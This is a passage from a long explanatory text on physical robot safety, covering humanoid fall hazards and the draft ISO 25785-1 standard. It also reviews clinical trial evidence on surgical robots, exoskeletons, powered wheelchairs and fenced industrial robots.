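The stronger approach is the subject of a lawsuit against the American company Figure AI. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, filed the complaint on 21 November 2025 in a federal court in northern California. He alleges that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives. According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Gruendel says he had warned that the robots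 could fracture a human skull, and that one cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. Figure AI says it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are false. No court decision on these claims has been widely reported.

If Gruendel's account is accurate, it describes a danger from a powered limb, which a fixed arm with strong motors also poses. Cutting the power to a malfunctioning fixed arm ends the blow, but cutting the power to a strong humanoid also makes it fall, possibly onto the person someone was trying to protect.

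Humanoid makers told reporters that they knew of no serious injury or death caused by one of their robots, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. The article also mentions a humanoid that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. This record is weak evidence about the safety of larger numbers of robots working close to people, because humanoids are only starting to enter workplaces, and Agility's robots at an auto-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage. Humanoids are also getting heavier, with some approaching 200 pounds (about 90 kg).

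### A standard for robots that balance

No published ISO standard yet covers a humanoid's balance at work. According to a proposal on BSI's website, a new one was needed because the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that actively balance, ISO 10218, for industrial robots, doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't apply to industrial sites.

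The new standard will be ISO 25785-1. ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists it as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements could still change. The standard covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. A second part will cover installing them for particular jobs.

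*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, says that work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which matches Mint's report that ISO's experts expect to publish it by mid-2028. The group wants to specify safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. Europe also plans to adopt the standard, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, which records a project that began in March 2026.

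Publishing the draft won't settle the matter for homes, because it applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and leaves out household and medical robots. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled only by a human operator, for example by remote control. ISO refers makers of non-industrial robots to other standards such as ISO 13482. A family with small children and no safety engineer may therefore share a room with a humanoid that a factory would have to assess under the new rules.

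Researchers haven't filled this gap either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, while fewer dealt with standards or cybersecurity. It found that research lags behind the technology in applying the key safety standards.

### Can designers avoid the fall?

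Better prediction could prevent some falls. Ding and colleagues describe a neural network that estimates, moment by moment, whether a humanoid can still reach a balanced stop. If the chance is dropping, the network triggers the stop early. This should help when a robot loses its balance gradually, such as by leaning further and further while reaching for something. It can't do much if the battery disconnects mid-step. The network also learns from data and gives a probability, so it doesn't supply the failure rate that certification requires.

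Other companies are adding separate safety computing. Mint reports that Nvidia has announced a safety system for humanoids that interprets sensor data and stops the robot when conditions are unsafe. An Nvidia executive told the paper that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" have to exchange information often. This exchange could prevent unnecessary stops, but it makes the safety system less independent. So does putting ordinary and safety computing on one board. The robot also still needs working legs to carry out the stop.

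Another approach is to control how the robot falls. Neura Robotics, a German company, makes a two-legged humanoid weighing 176 pounds (80 kg). The company's founder told Mint that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance, and if it can't, it collapses onto itself. Collapsing in place endangers a smaller area than toppling over, although someone kneeling beside the robot would still be in danger.

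The value of this design depends on what the joints do without power. Brakes that lock every joint would make the robot rigid, so it might stay standing if both feet were on the floor but would topple in the middle of a step. Loose joints would let it crumple in an uncontrolled direction. Joints with enough built-in friction or damping could let it sink more slowly, but the motors would have to work harder in every normal step. Ding and colleagues note that earlier research on falling aimed to keep robots upright or limit the damage from a fall, and did not provide certified protection for people.

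A robot can also lower itself before anything goes wrong. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that Agility's latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. If kneeling lowers an 80 kg robot's centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.5 metres, a later fall would release about 390 joules instead of 706. A kneeling or seated posture that is stable without power would help more, because the motors could then switch off and the robot would be fail-passive for as long as the person stayed.

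The robot still has to detect the person in time and keep its balance on the way down. With kneeling, people depend on the balancing software for perhaps a second or two per encounter instead of all day. In a busy corridor, though, the robot would get little done.

Wheels offer the most complete solution, provided the base is wide enough to stay upright without power. Brooks calls wheeled robots "inherently safer" than something that can fall on a person because it loses power. A robot with two wheels side by side still has to balance, which is why the draft ISO standard covers it. With four wheels set well apart, cutting the power and applying the brakes can again be a safe response.

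A tall wheeled robot can still tip if it brakes too hard. It starts to tip when its deceleration exceeds

gravity × distance from the centre of mass forward to the front wheels ÷ height of the centre of mass.

If a robot's centre of mass is 90 cm up and 25 cm behind its front wheels, it can decelerate at up to about 2.7 m/s² without tipping forward, so it needs at least 18 cm to stop from 1 m/s. Moving the batteries into the base to lower the centre of mass to 40 cm would more than double that limit. Adding extra weight low down makes the robot steadier still, but it also makes a collision at floor level worse.

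A robot on wheels can't handle stairs or rough ground, which matters in many homes but much less in a factory with level floors. The usual argument for legs is that workplaces suit the human body, so a robot of the same shape can take over the work without any rebuilding. Brooks replies that a robot in human spaces will have humans around it, and that if people have to stay out, a machine built for the job makes more sense. He expects humanoids to have wheels for feet soon, and people to keep calling them humanoids.

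## What does surgery show about passive and active robots?

A surgical robot has to cut only where it should and stop when the surgeon wants it to. The patient can't keep three metres away, because the robot has to work inside the body. Limiting its force to a painless level wouldn't help, because the surgeon wants the blade to cut.

Hip and knee replacements allow a useful comparison of robots because surgeons have done them with machines that hold a guide, limit where the surgeon can push a saw, or cut the bone by themselves. In a knee replacement, the surgeon trims the worn ends of the thigh and shin bones and covers them with artificial surfaces. In a hip replacement, the surgeon hollows out the top of the thigh bone and fits a metal stem inside it. Bone is stiff, so it keeps the shape it had in a scan taken before surgery, and the surgical team can clamp it or track it with a camera.

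### Who moves the blade?

*A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* sorts surgical robots into passive, semi-active and active ones. They differ mainly in who moves the tool while it cuts.

| Class | Who moves the tool | What the computer can prevent | How the surgeon stops the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | The surgeon | A cut off the planned line, while the tool stays in the guide | Stops moving the tool |
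| Semi-active | The surgeon, within limits that the robot enforces | A cut outside the planned volume | Stops pushing, or switches off the tool |
| Active | The robot | Any movement that its program excludes | Presses an emergency stop |

A passive surgical robot may still have motors. It can use them to position a guide before it locks, but it supplies no motion during the cut. *A Timeline of Clinical Applications of Robots in Cranial Neurosurgery* describes such arms as effectively powered off during the operation. A cobot with no drive motor, by contrast, is always passive.

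The labels also vary by author. *Robotic-assisted unicompartmental knee arthroplasty* uses "passive" for systems that only recommend where to cut. *Current concepts in robotic total hip arthroplasty* also classes the da Vinci as passive, although its motors move every instrument, presumably because a surgeon at a console directs each movement. Comparing the safety of two "passive" systems therefore requires checking what their motors can do.

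### One operation with each kind of robot

*Preliminary clinical experience of robot-assisted surgery in treatment with genioplasty* describes surgeons reshaping the chin with the help of a robot arm. The surgeon exposes the bone and attaches markers that a camera can follow. Guided by the navigation system, the surgeon moves the drill to the planned position and confirms it, and the arm then locks itself. After the drilling, the surgeon saws the bone along the planned curve.

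A foot switch can cut off the instrument's movement, and the surgeon can stop the whole system at any time. But the arm isn't always passive. If readings pass a set threshold during drilling, the arm stops and returns to a safe position by itself, which requires working motors.

In knee surgery, a passive robot can hold a slotted guide against the bone while the surgeon saws through the slot. If the computer has put the guide in the wrong place, the surgeon has a chance to notice before cutting.

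The Mako, made by the American company Stryker, is semi-active. The surgeon plans the operation on a CT scan, fixes trackers to the thigh and shin bones, and touches points on each bone with a probe. The computer uses these points to match the scan to the patient's leg, a step called registration. The surgeon then guides a saw mounted on the robot's arm. The arm keeps the blade in the planned plane, and its motors create a virtual wall at the edge of the planned cut.

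Smith & Nephew's Navio system leaves the surgeon's hand free to move. If the tool passes the planned limit, the system stops the cutting instead of blocking the movement.

The Acrobot, an earlier semi-active robot from Imperial College London, used less motor power during the cut. A large arm brought a small one to the leg, then locked and switched off. The surgeon moved the cutter by a handle on the small arm, whose weak motors resisted at the boundary. A faulty controller could therefore push only with the small arm's motors.

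In 1999 Peshkin and Colgate suggested using cobots for surgery, where the surgeon's sense of touch matters as much as safety, but they offered no clinical results.

ROBODOC is an active robot, first used on patients in 1992. For a hip replacement, the surgeon chooses the size and position of the stem on a planning computer. The surgeon then opens the hip, removes the head of the thigh bone, fixes the bone rigidly and registers it. The robot mills the cavity with a spinning cutter while the surgeon watches with a stop button at hand. If the bone shifts, a monitor halts the cutting. The surgeon then fits the stem by hand.

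Poor registration is dangerous with all three kinds of robot. If the computer's recorded position for the bone is 3 mm too far left, the guide, the virtual wall or the milled cavity will be 3 mm off too. Weaker motors don't correct the error, though a surgeon holding the saw may notice that something looks wrong.

### What happened when a robot milled the bone

ROBODOC's designers wanted a closer fit between stem and bone. Surgeons usually shape the cavity by hammering in a toothed rasp, which can leave gaps or split the bone. If the stem is not cemented, bone has to grow onto its surface, so gaps may matter.

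In *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement* (2003), Honl, Dierk and colleagues randomly assigned 154 patients at a German hospital to ROBODOC or the rasp. The robotic system failed in 13 of the 74 operations that began with it, and the surgeons finished those by hand. The table compares the other 61 with the 80 manual operations. The dislocation and revision figures come from *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty*, a review of the hip trials.

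| Result | ROBODOC | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average operating time | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Average difference in leg length | 0.2 cm | 1.0 cm |
| Dislocated hips | 11 (18%) | 3 (4%) |
| Patients needing revision surgery | 9 (15%) | 2 (3%) |

The robot was more accurate, but its patients did worse on the most important complications. Leaving out the 13 failed operations makes the comparison less reliable, but it can't explain the high dislocation rate. Even if none of those 13 hips had dislocated, the rate among all 74 patients would still have been 15%.

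Honl and colleagues blamed the dislocations on damage to the muscles that steady the hip. When they reoperated on patients with dislocated hips, they found a torn tendon in one of those muscles. The damage apparently happened while the robot was following its plan, since the cutter needs a clear path into the bone and the team has to hold the leg and soft tissue out of its way. A stop button doesn't help much with such damage, because nobody in the room sees a malfunction.

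Other studies suggest that the damage wasn't inevitable. *No functional impairment after Robodoc total hip arthroplasty* used cameras to record how 25 ROBODOC patients and 25 conventional patients walked. Neither group walked normally after six months, and their loss of sideways hip movement didn't differ significantly. The route into the hip may have mattered as much as the robot. Honl and colleagues went in from the front and side, whereas surgeons in an American trial of 134 hips, listed in *Clinical, functional, and radiological outcomes of robotic assisted versus conventional total hip*, reached the joint from behind.

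Milling also prevented some injuries. In one trial from the review of hip trials, the thigh bone broke during five operations with the hand rasp, all in women, which was significantly more often than in the robot group. In another trial, with 71 patients, severe embolic events were less common with ROBODOC. These happen when material such as fat or marrow enters the bloodstream, and hammering a rasp into the bone can force it there.

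According to *Cement Removal from the Femur Using the ROBODOC System in Revision Total*, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared an improved ROBODOC in 2008. By then surgeons were also using it on knees. Young-Hoo Kim and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned about 1,400 patients to ROBODOC or conventional knee replacement and followed most of them for at least ten years. They found no difference in pain, function or how long the implants lasted. The follow-up was long enough that any benefits from ROBODOC's precision would probably have appeared.

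### Does it help if the surgeon holds the saw?

A semi-active robot leaves the surgeon's hand on the tool, so the surgeon can feel the bone and change direction during the cut. The Acrobot trial compared 13 partial knee replacements done with such a robot to 15 done with ordinary instruments. Cobb and colleagues reported in 2006 that every Acrobot operation brought the leg within 2 degrees of its planned alignment, compared with 40% of the conventional ones. The robot operations took longer. Patients with more accurate alignment tended to score better in the first three months, but the trial was too small to establish whether accuracy was the reason. Some of the researchers had developed the robot.

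Twenty years later, University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes as a surgeon* (2026) reported the results of RACER-Knee, a much larger trial of the Mako with 339 patients, 33 surgeons and 10 UK hospitals. The main measure was the Forgotten Joint Score, which runs from 0 to 100. A higher score means patients notice their artificial joint less in daily life.

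*RACER-Knee Trial* (Vaishya, 2026) reports that after a year, the average score was 49.2 with the robot and 50.2 without it. After adjustment, the 95% confidence interval ran from 7.5 points worse with the robot to 4.5 points better. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 12-point difference, so they could rule out a benefit that large, but not a small one. Pain and walking ability were also similar, and 16 patients in each group had a serious adverse event.

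The Mako was more precise. On average, the leg's final alignment was 2.0 degrees from the plan with the robot and 2.8 degrees without it. On a shin 40 cm long, the extra 0.8 degrees moves the ankle by less than 6 mm. The robot also added 10.5 minutes to the operation and about £950 to its cost. NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments, reports more than 115,000 knee procedures in the UK in 2023. At that price, using the robot for all of them would cost an extra £109 million a year.

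The result is credible partly because the patients didn't know which operation they had received. Surgeons using the Mako make small cuts in the shin for the tracker pins, so the researchers gave the other group matching cuts. All the surgeons had used the Mako before, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the lack of benefit. Stryker paid the extra costs of the robotic surgery but took no part in the analysis.

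Edward Davis, one of the trial's two leaders, thinks surgeons need a better understanding of the ideal position for each patient's implant. If the plan is wrong for a patient, following it more precisely won't help. The trial let surgeons choose their own approach to alignment, so it tested the Mako as they use it in practice. Choosing better implant positions could still make the robot's precision worth paying for. The team will follow the patients for ten years, which may reveal a difference in how many need another operation.

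### Is it the arm or the planning?

Robotic surgery usually comes with a detailed scan, a three-dimensional plan and cameras that track the bones. A surgeon can use all of these without a robot. A trial that compares robotic surgery with surgery using only ordinary instruments therefore can't show how much the robot's arm contributes.

Some of ROBODOC's success in matching leg lengths may therefore come from its planning computer. RACER-Knee gave both groups the same kind of CT scan and a three-dimensional plan. According to the trial's registration, in Epistemonikos' *A comparison of standard versus robotic total knee replacement*, this was to isolate the robot's effect from that of surgical planning. But only the robot group had live tracking, so the 0.8-degree gain still can't be credited to the arm alone.

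RASKAL, an Australian trial, came closer to testing the arm itself. It compared the Mako with computer navigation, which tracks the bones and shows the surgeon where to cut but has no robotic arm. *Robotic-assisted surgery and kinematic alignment in total knee arthroplasty (RASKAL study)* (MacDessi, Harris and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-by-two design that also compared two ways of planning the leg's alignment, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the plan from that of the machine.

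Meneghini (2026) reports the results for 303 patients in *From My Perspective™…The Incision Point…The Robot in the Room*, an editorial critical of how surgeons have adopted these robots. After two years, the two technologies differed by 2.8 points on a 100-point score for pain, function and quality of life, which was not statistically significant. Satisfaction didn't differ either.

The arm made some things easier for the surgeon. It shortened the operation by 11.5 minutes compared with navigation, and the surgeons preferred it in 82% of cases. The time saved is compatible with RACER-Knee, where the robot took longer than ordinary instruments, because navigation can also add time to an operation.

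The arm also seems to have protected a ligament at the back of the knee, which a saw can damage if it cuts too deep. When surgeons planned the implant's position around the patient's own ligaments, this ligament stayed intact in 94% of robotic operations and 69% of navigated ones. A virtual wall is meant to protect tissue beyond the cut, so this is some of the best evidence that the arm itself adds a benefit. After two years, though, patients who had robotic surgery didn't have better knees than those who had navigated surgery.

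The surgical plan brought a different benefit. Surgeons had to loosen soft tissue in 8.1% of operations when they fitted the implant around the patient's ligaments, compared with 44.8% when they aimed for a standard straight leg. Meneghini points out that modern navigation can support the same plan without a robotic arm. A hospital that introduced a robot and the new plan together could easily attribute the plan's benefit to the robot.

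### What does each increase in power add?

A robot can improve surgical accuracy even if it only positions a guide. *Improved surgical accuracy in total knee arthroplasty using the ROSA® knee system* (Möller, Kasabji and colleagues, 2025) compared ROSA with conventional surgery in 77 patients. The ROSA arm positions the guide, and the surgeon makes the cut. Patients and surgeons knew which method they were using, which could have affected patients' reports of their recovery but is less likely to have changed the measured angles.

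The ligament result suggests that letting the robot hold back the saw adds protection against cutting too far. When the robot drives the cutter, the cavity is more regular and, in some hip trials, fewer bones broke. In the knee, neither approach has produced a clear long-term gain for patients. Sacco, Tecame and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic vs. conventional total knee arthroplasty over two decades*, reviewed nine randomised trials of active and semi-active robots. The robots reduced the number of badly aligned legs, but patients did not do significantly better overall.

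Most trials compare one robot with ordinary instruments, and they cover different joints, implants and decades. Comparing ROBODOC's 18% dislocation rate with the results of the Mako knee trials can't show that semi-active robots are safer, because a replaced hip dislocates far more easily than a replaced knee. A direct test would randomly assign surgeons a locked guide, a semi-active arm or an active robot for the same operation, with the same plan and tracking.

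Studies without random assignment give robots more credit:

- Kanakala, Sugand and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Assisted Versus Manual Unicompartmental Knee Arthroplasty*, combined 34 studies of 68,196 partial knee replacements and found about a third lower odds of complications with robots.
- *Substantial improvement in short-term survivorship in patients receiving robotic arm-assisted medial unicompartmental* reports a 78% lower rate of repeat surgery with the robot at a hospital in Brisbane. But the robot group received a different implant, and the operations took place over 22 years.
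- *Robot-assisted total hip arthroplasty* describes a study of more than 16,000 matched patients, in which 0.09% of robot patients and 0.39% of the others returned to hospital with a dislocated hip.

Such large studies can detect rare complications that a trial of 300 patients would miss. However, hospitals that buy robots may have more experienced surgeons or healthier patients, and matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded. Other evidence is less favourable. Araujo (2024), in *AJRR Study*, found in American registry data that robots didn't reduce repeat surgery within two years of a cementless knee replacement. *Asia-Pacific expert consensus on robotic-assisted hip and knee arthroplasty* reviewed the mixed evidence on hips, and 93% of its panel agreed that robots don't significantly reduce dislocations.

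*MINARO HD* explains that large robot arms such as ROBODOC and the Mako have to move slowly because of their mass, and take up space beside an already crowded operating table. A small robot that the surgeon attaches to the bone has little inertia and a short reach, which physically limits where it can cut. But attaching it takes work, and in one study, spinal operations with a bone-mounted robot took 30 minutes longer on average than those where the surgeon placed the screws freehand.

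In knee replacement, then, the main reasons to give the robot more power are convenience and protecting nearby tissue. Much of the precision comes from planning and tracking, which a surgeon can also use with a passive guide.

### Robots that work alone on soft tissue

Soft tissue stretches, slides and bleeds, so a robot can't just follow a path planned on a scan. It has to keep tracking the tissue and adjusting its movements. Having a surgeon move the tool solves this problem, but then every movement needs a skilled surgeon.

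In 2022 a team at Johns Hopkins University used a robot called STAR to sew together the cut ends of the small intestine in living pigs. The software proposed plans for where to put the stitches, and a human operator chose one and supervised the work.

Ji Woong Kim, Axel Krieger and colleagues went further in *SRT-H* (2025). Their robot carried out the part of a gallbladder removal in which a surgeon clips a duct and an artery shut and then cuts both. It learned from recordings of people doing the procedure on pig gallbladders. One neural network chooses the next step and describes it in words, such as an instruction to grip the duct, and another turns those words into movements. A person can also correct the robot with an instruction in words.

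The researchers tested it on eight gallbladders that weren't in its training data. It completed all 17 steps on every one without human help, although more slowly than a surgeon. This is strong evidence that a robot can adapt to differences in anatomy, which ROBODOC's fixed path could not do. But the organs had already been removed from the pigs, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. Eight successes are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 30%.

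The emergency stop is less useful here than in bone surgery. When ROBODOC failed during Honl and colleagues' trial, the bone stayed where it was and the surgeon could finish by hand. If a robot cuts an artery in the wrong place, the bleeding continues after the robot stops, and someone has to reach the artery and close it. A surgeon who can take over at once is therefore as necessary as the stop button.

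## Which tasks need the robot's own strength?

A surgeon can push a saw through bone without help, so a knee operation can go well with a robot that only holds a guide. A carer lifting a grown man out of bed needs the robot to supply force, and so does someone with paralysed legs who wants to walk across a room. Five questions help decide whether a task justifies a strong robot.

1. Can a person supply the energy? Energy is often easier to find than force. Raising a 500 kg engine by one metre takes 4,900 joules, which a worker turning a winch at 75 watts could supply in little more than a minute. No worker could lift the engine directly.
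2. What harm follows if the robot does nothing? Someone may injure their back doing the job by hand, or a patient may stay in bed all day.
3. Who is within its reach? A trained worker can step back from a robot, but a patient hanging in a sling can't.
4. Can a mistaken action be undone? A robot can retrieve a box it put on the wrong shelf, but an older person may never fully recover from a broken hip.
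5. Would a weaker device, or distance from people, do the job?

Sometimes one of the answers is enough to decide, so they can't simply be added up into a score. If a spring works as well as a motor, nobody needs to estimate how often the motor would go wrong. The comparison with a weaker device is also the easiest for buyers to skip, because almost any strong machine looks good compared with no help at all.

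### Do healthy workers need a motor?

An exoskeleton is a frame or suit that supports the wearer's movements. A passive back exoskeleton has springs or elastic bands that stretch as the wearer bends down and return the energy as the wearer straightens up. A powered one has motors, usually at the hips.

*Effects of an active exoskeleton on the muscle activity of the erector* (Hasenmaier, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which healthy young adults lifted a 15 kg box with and without the Apogee, a powered exoskeleton weighing about 8 kg. Electrodes on the skin recorded how hard the muscles along the spine worked, as a percentage of each volunteer's maximum. The table gives the averages for 16 people lifting with a bent back and nearly straight legs.

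| Condition | Back-muscle activity |
|---|---|
| No exoskeleton | 69.8% |
| Exoskeleton with its motors off | 59.2% |
| Half support | 50.7% |
| Full support | 42.4% |

The motors helped, but nearly two-fifths of the total reduction came from wearing the device with its motors off. When the volunteers squatted to lift, full support lowered the activity from 67.4% to 49.7%, but the differences between the motor settings weren't statistically significant.

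Spring-based devices also save effort. In *Physiological and perceptual effects of two passive back-support exoskeletons during repetitive lifting* (Voß, Deicke and colleagues, 2026), 26 adults lowered and raised a kettlebell for five minutes at a time. Energy use fell by 13.9% with a rigid sprung frame and by 9.4% with a soft elastic suit. But these figures are for energy use per kilogram of person and device combined, which favours the heavier frame. Based on the average masses, the volunteers used about 9% less energy with the frame and 8% less with the suit. Neither device significantly changed the activity of the trunk muscles.

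Muscle activity doesn't reliably indicate the load on the spine. In *Dissociation between muscle activation, spinal joint load, and subjective perception in passive*, a passive exoskeleton lowered both back-muscle activity and the estimated force on the lower spine in 12 adults, but the change in one didn't predict the change in the other. These laboratory sessions were also far too short to show whether the device prevents back injuries, which is the reason for buying it.

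An exoskeleton for walking has to save more energy than the wearer spends carrying it. *A Rigid-Flexible Coupled Lower Limb Exoskeleton for Enhancing Load-Bearing Ambulation* measured the energy people used while walking with a 15 kg load. They used 5.18 watts per kilogram of body weight without the device, 4.74 with its motors off and 4.06 with them on. The device helped even without power because its frame transfers load away from the body. The powered knee device in *A Single-Source Dual-Drive Flexible Knee Assistive Exoskeleton for Elderly Daily Locomotion* reduced the energy six people used on level ground by 10.0% compared with wearing it without assistance, but by only 4.3% compared with not wearing it.

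The choice of comparison therefore matters. *Enhancing sit-to-stand transitions and walking efficiency in older adults with a soft* reports that a powered suit cut the energy cost of walking by 13.6% in nine older adults, compared with wearing the same suit switched off. Some of that saving may only offset the extra effort of wearing the suit. Springs don't always save energy. *Walking with a Passive Hip Exoskeleton and Wearables* found no significant change in the energy that active older adults used.

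For a healthy worker who lifts things, a spring-based device is sensible to try first, because the worker can supply the energy and the device can't start a movement by itself. Motors are easier to justify for someone who lifts heavy loads with a bent back all day. But the wearer can't step out of a motorized device's reach, so a push at the wrong moment acts directly on the hips and back it is supposed to protect.

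### What can motors do for paralysed legs?

People whose legs are paralysed can't use their leg muscles to power walking. Some of them walk in braces that lock the knees, swinging each leg forward from the hip and pushing on a walking frame with their arms. This is exhausting, and many stop using the braces.

Rodríguez-Fernández, Lobo-Prat and colleagues compared such braces with the ABLE exoskeleton, which has a motor at each knee (*Comparing walking with knee-ankle-foot orthoses and a knee-powered exoskeleton after spinal cord*, 2022). Ten people with complete paralysis of the legs trained for ten sessions with each device, in random order. Walking a metre took 1.90 ml of oxygen per kilogram of body weight with the braces and 1.61 ml with the exoskeleton, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small group. The participants didn't walk significantly further in six minutes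 with the exoskeleton, although their steps were 26% longer and they felt safer.

The motors may have been in the wrong place, since added strength helps only if it replaces effort the person can't make. Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the ReWalk, which has motors at the hips as well as the knees, cut oxygen use by about 24% compared with braces.

The powered exoskeleton did not appear more dangerous than the braces. In *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability of the...*, Rodríguez-Fernández, Lobo-Prat and colleagues (2025) counted 17 adverse events with the exoskeleton and 31 with the braces. Staff attributed two of the exoskeleton events and four of the brace events to the devices themselves. Eight of the brace events were pain in one skilled participant who had asked for harder training. A therapist was always nearby,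 and some of the researchers work for the exoskeleton's maker.

Results at home were less encouraging. Spungen, Dematt and colleagues (2024), in *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, randomly assigned 161 American veterans to use either a wheelchair alone or a wheelchair and a ReWalk exoskeleton for four months. Mental health improved by a worthwhile amount in 15% of the exoskeleton group and 17% of the wheelchair-only group, and physical results were similarly close. People used the exoskeleton for an average of 86 minutes a week. US regulators require a trained companion to accompany the user, and not having one accounted for 44% of the reported reasons for not using the device.

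Because use was so low and many people left early, the trial is a weak test of what regular walking could do. *Exoskeleton home and community use in people with complete spinal cord injury* (van Dijsseldonk, van Nes and colleagues, 2020), a Dutch study of 14 people, reported use on a median of 9 days out of 16. Some smaller studies in the review *Actively Controlled Exoskeletons Show Improved Function and Neuroplasticity Compared to Passive Control* also found better quality of life. But a wheelchair already met most of the veterans' need to get around, and they could use it without waiting for a companion.

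### When a stronger machine gives people more control

The case for passive robots depends on someone being strong enough to move them. When Peshkin and Colgate left the drive motor out of their cobot, a healthy car worker supplied the energy. If a wheelchair has no motor, the energy has to come from the user's arms or, if those are too weak, from someone pushing the chair. The person pushing then decides when to leave and which way to go, whereas a motor lets the user decide. Someone who can't push a braked walking frame such as the RT Walker has no control over it, however safe it is.

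This objection is serious because it uses the same measure as the argument for weak robots. If human control means being able to start, steer, resist and stop a machine, a powered wheelchair gives its user three of these abilities that an unpowered one may not. Limiting the motor may move control from a disabled person to a helper, rather than return it to people in general.

Hirata's pedal-driven wheelchair shows how closely a robot's strength has to match the person using it. The chair suits someone paralyzed on one side, because the healthy leg turns the pedals and the other leg follows. A rider who stops on a steep climb may need the motors' help to get moving again. On a descent, the rider may panic and lose control of both the pedals and the handbrake, so a computer has to be able to brake the chair.

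The objection applies only if the person who needs the robot's strength also commands it. The table lists the person who needs the strength separately from the operator and bystanders.

| Machine | The person who relies on it | The operator or helper | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair pushed by a helper | Can only ask | Starts, steers and stops it | Can ask the helper to stop |
| Powered wheelchair | Starts, steers and stops it | Often nobody | Have to trust the driver or move away |
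| ABLE exoskeleton | Can trigger each step by moving the thigh | A therapist can trigger steps with buttons instead | Little affected unless the user falls |
| Powered patient hoist | Can only ask, unless they hold the controls | Raises, lowers and moves it | Can ask the carer to stop |

These people's interests can conflict. A powered wheelchair and its user might weigh 180 kg together. At 1.8 m/s, about the speed of a brisk walk, they carry

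½ × 180 × 1.8² = 292 joules,

almost three times as much as the loaded cobot that was rolling at 1 m/s. A pedestrian would prefer a weaker chair. But to climb a ramp that rises one metre in twelve, the same chair has to push with about 147 newtons. A motor limited to 100 newtons would be gentler on a pedestrian's shin, and it would leave the user at the bottom of the ramp.

Limiting the speed is a better compromise. Halving the speed near people cuts the energy to 73 joules and still lets the chair climb. The user arrives later but chooses where to go.

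It is harder to decide fairly who should be able to stop a robot. In a factory, anyone who sees a robot do something dangerous should be able to press the emergency stop. But a similar button on the back of a wheelchair would let any stranger immobilise its user, perhaps in the middle of a road. A therapist's stop button on an exoskeleton can be useful while someone is learning to balance, but becomes intrusive once they can walk safely unsupervised. Users should normally have the final say over their own movement, though other people have a stronger claim to stop the machine when it is about to hit them.

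### Is therapy after a stroke a job for a strong robot?

After a stroke, many people practise moving a weak arm hundreds of times. A therapist can supply the energy for these movements, because an adult's arm weighs only about 4 kg, but a therapist's time is expensive. The MIT-Manus robot, which Neville Hogan and Hermano Igo Krebs developed, guides the patient's hand through movements shown on a screen and helps when the patient can't finish one.

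RATULS, a British trial published in *The Lancet* in 2019, randomly assigned 770 stroke patients to training with this robot, the same amount of extra therapy from a person, or usual care. The extra sessions lasted 45 minutes, three times a week for 12 weeks. After three months, arm function had improved by the target amount in 44% of the robot group, 50% of the human therapy group and 42% of the usual care group. Neither kind of extra training was significantly better than usual care on this measure.

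Patients in arm therapy have to make an effort to relearn a movement, so the therapy can fail if a robot does too much for them. The motor needs just enough force to complete the movement, and the patient should be able to overpower it. Even a modest robot may be worth having where no therapist is available, but RATULS gives hospitals little reason to replace therapists with one.

### Heavy loads behind a fence

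A robot that lifts a 400 kg car body by 1.5 metres in three seconds needs

400 × 9.8 × 1.5 ÷ 3 = 1,960 watts.

A worker with a hand winch could supply the same energy in about 80 seconds. That is too slow for a line that finishes a car every minute, so the task needs a strong motor mainly for speed.

Making this robot safe to touch would remove most of its advantage. The formula for slow contact with a free chest would limit a machine carrying such a load to about 0.14 m/s. At that speed the lift would take more than ten seconds, and the robot could still crush anyone it trapped. Keeping everyone outside a locked fence works better, because a wrong movement then usually damages only a car body, which the factory can repair or scrap.

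Injury records suggest that strong robots prevent many more injuries than they cause. *Industrial robots, workers' safety, and health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compared American workplaces in areas with different exposure to industrial robots. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers. However, the study could not randomly assign robots to areas, and some of the dangerous work may have disappeared or moved elsewhere.

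The fence protects people only while they stay outside it. Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 41 robot-related deaths at work between 1992 and 2017. In 78% of them, the robot struck the person while moving under its own power, often during maintenance. While inside the fence, a worker needs to be able to disconnect the robot's power so that nobody else can reconnect it.

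Some heavy jobs can't be left to a robot behind a fence. Johnston and colleagues observe that full automation could eliminate strain injuries, but complicated repairs may need a worker on the spot. Peshkin and Colgate made a similar point about removing car doors, where human dexterity still mattered. In such jobs, either a strong robot has to work slowly or a balancing device has to carry the weight.

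### Places too dangerous for people

In 1986 radiation disabled robots that were clearing debris from a roof at the Chernobyl nuclear plant. The Soviet authorities then sent more than 3,000 people to clear it by hand, each for a few minutes at most. A robot that does nothing can be worse than one that makes mistakes if people have to go in instead.

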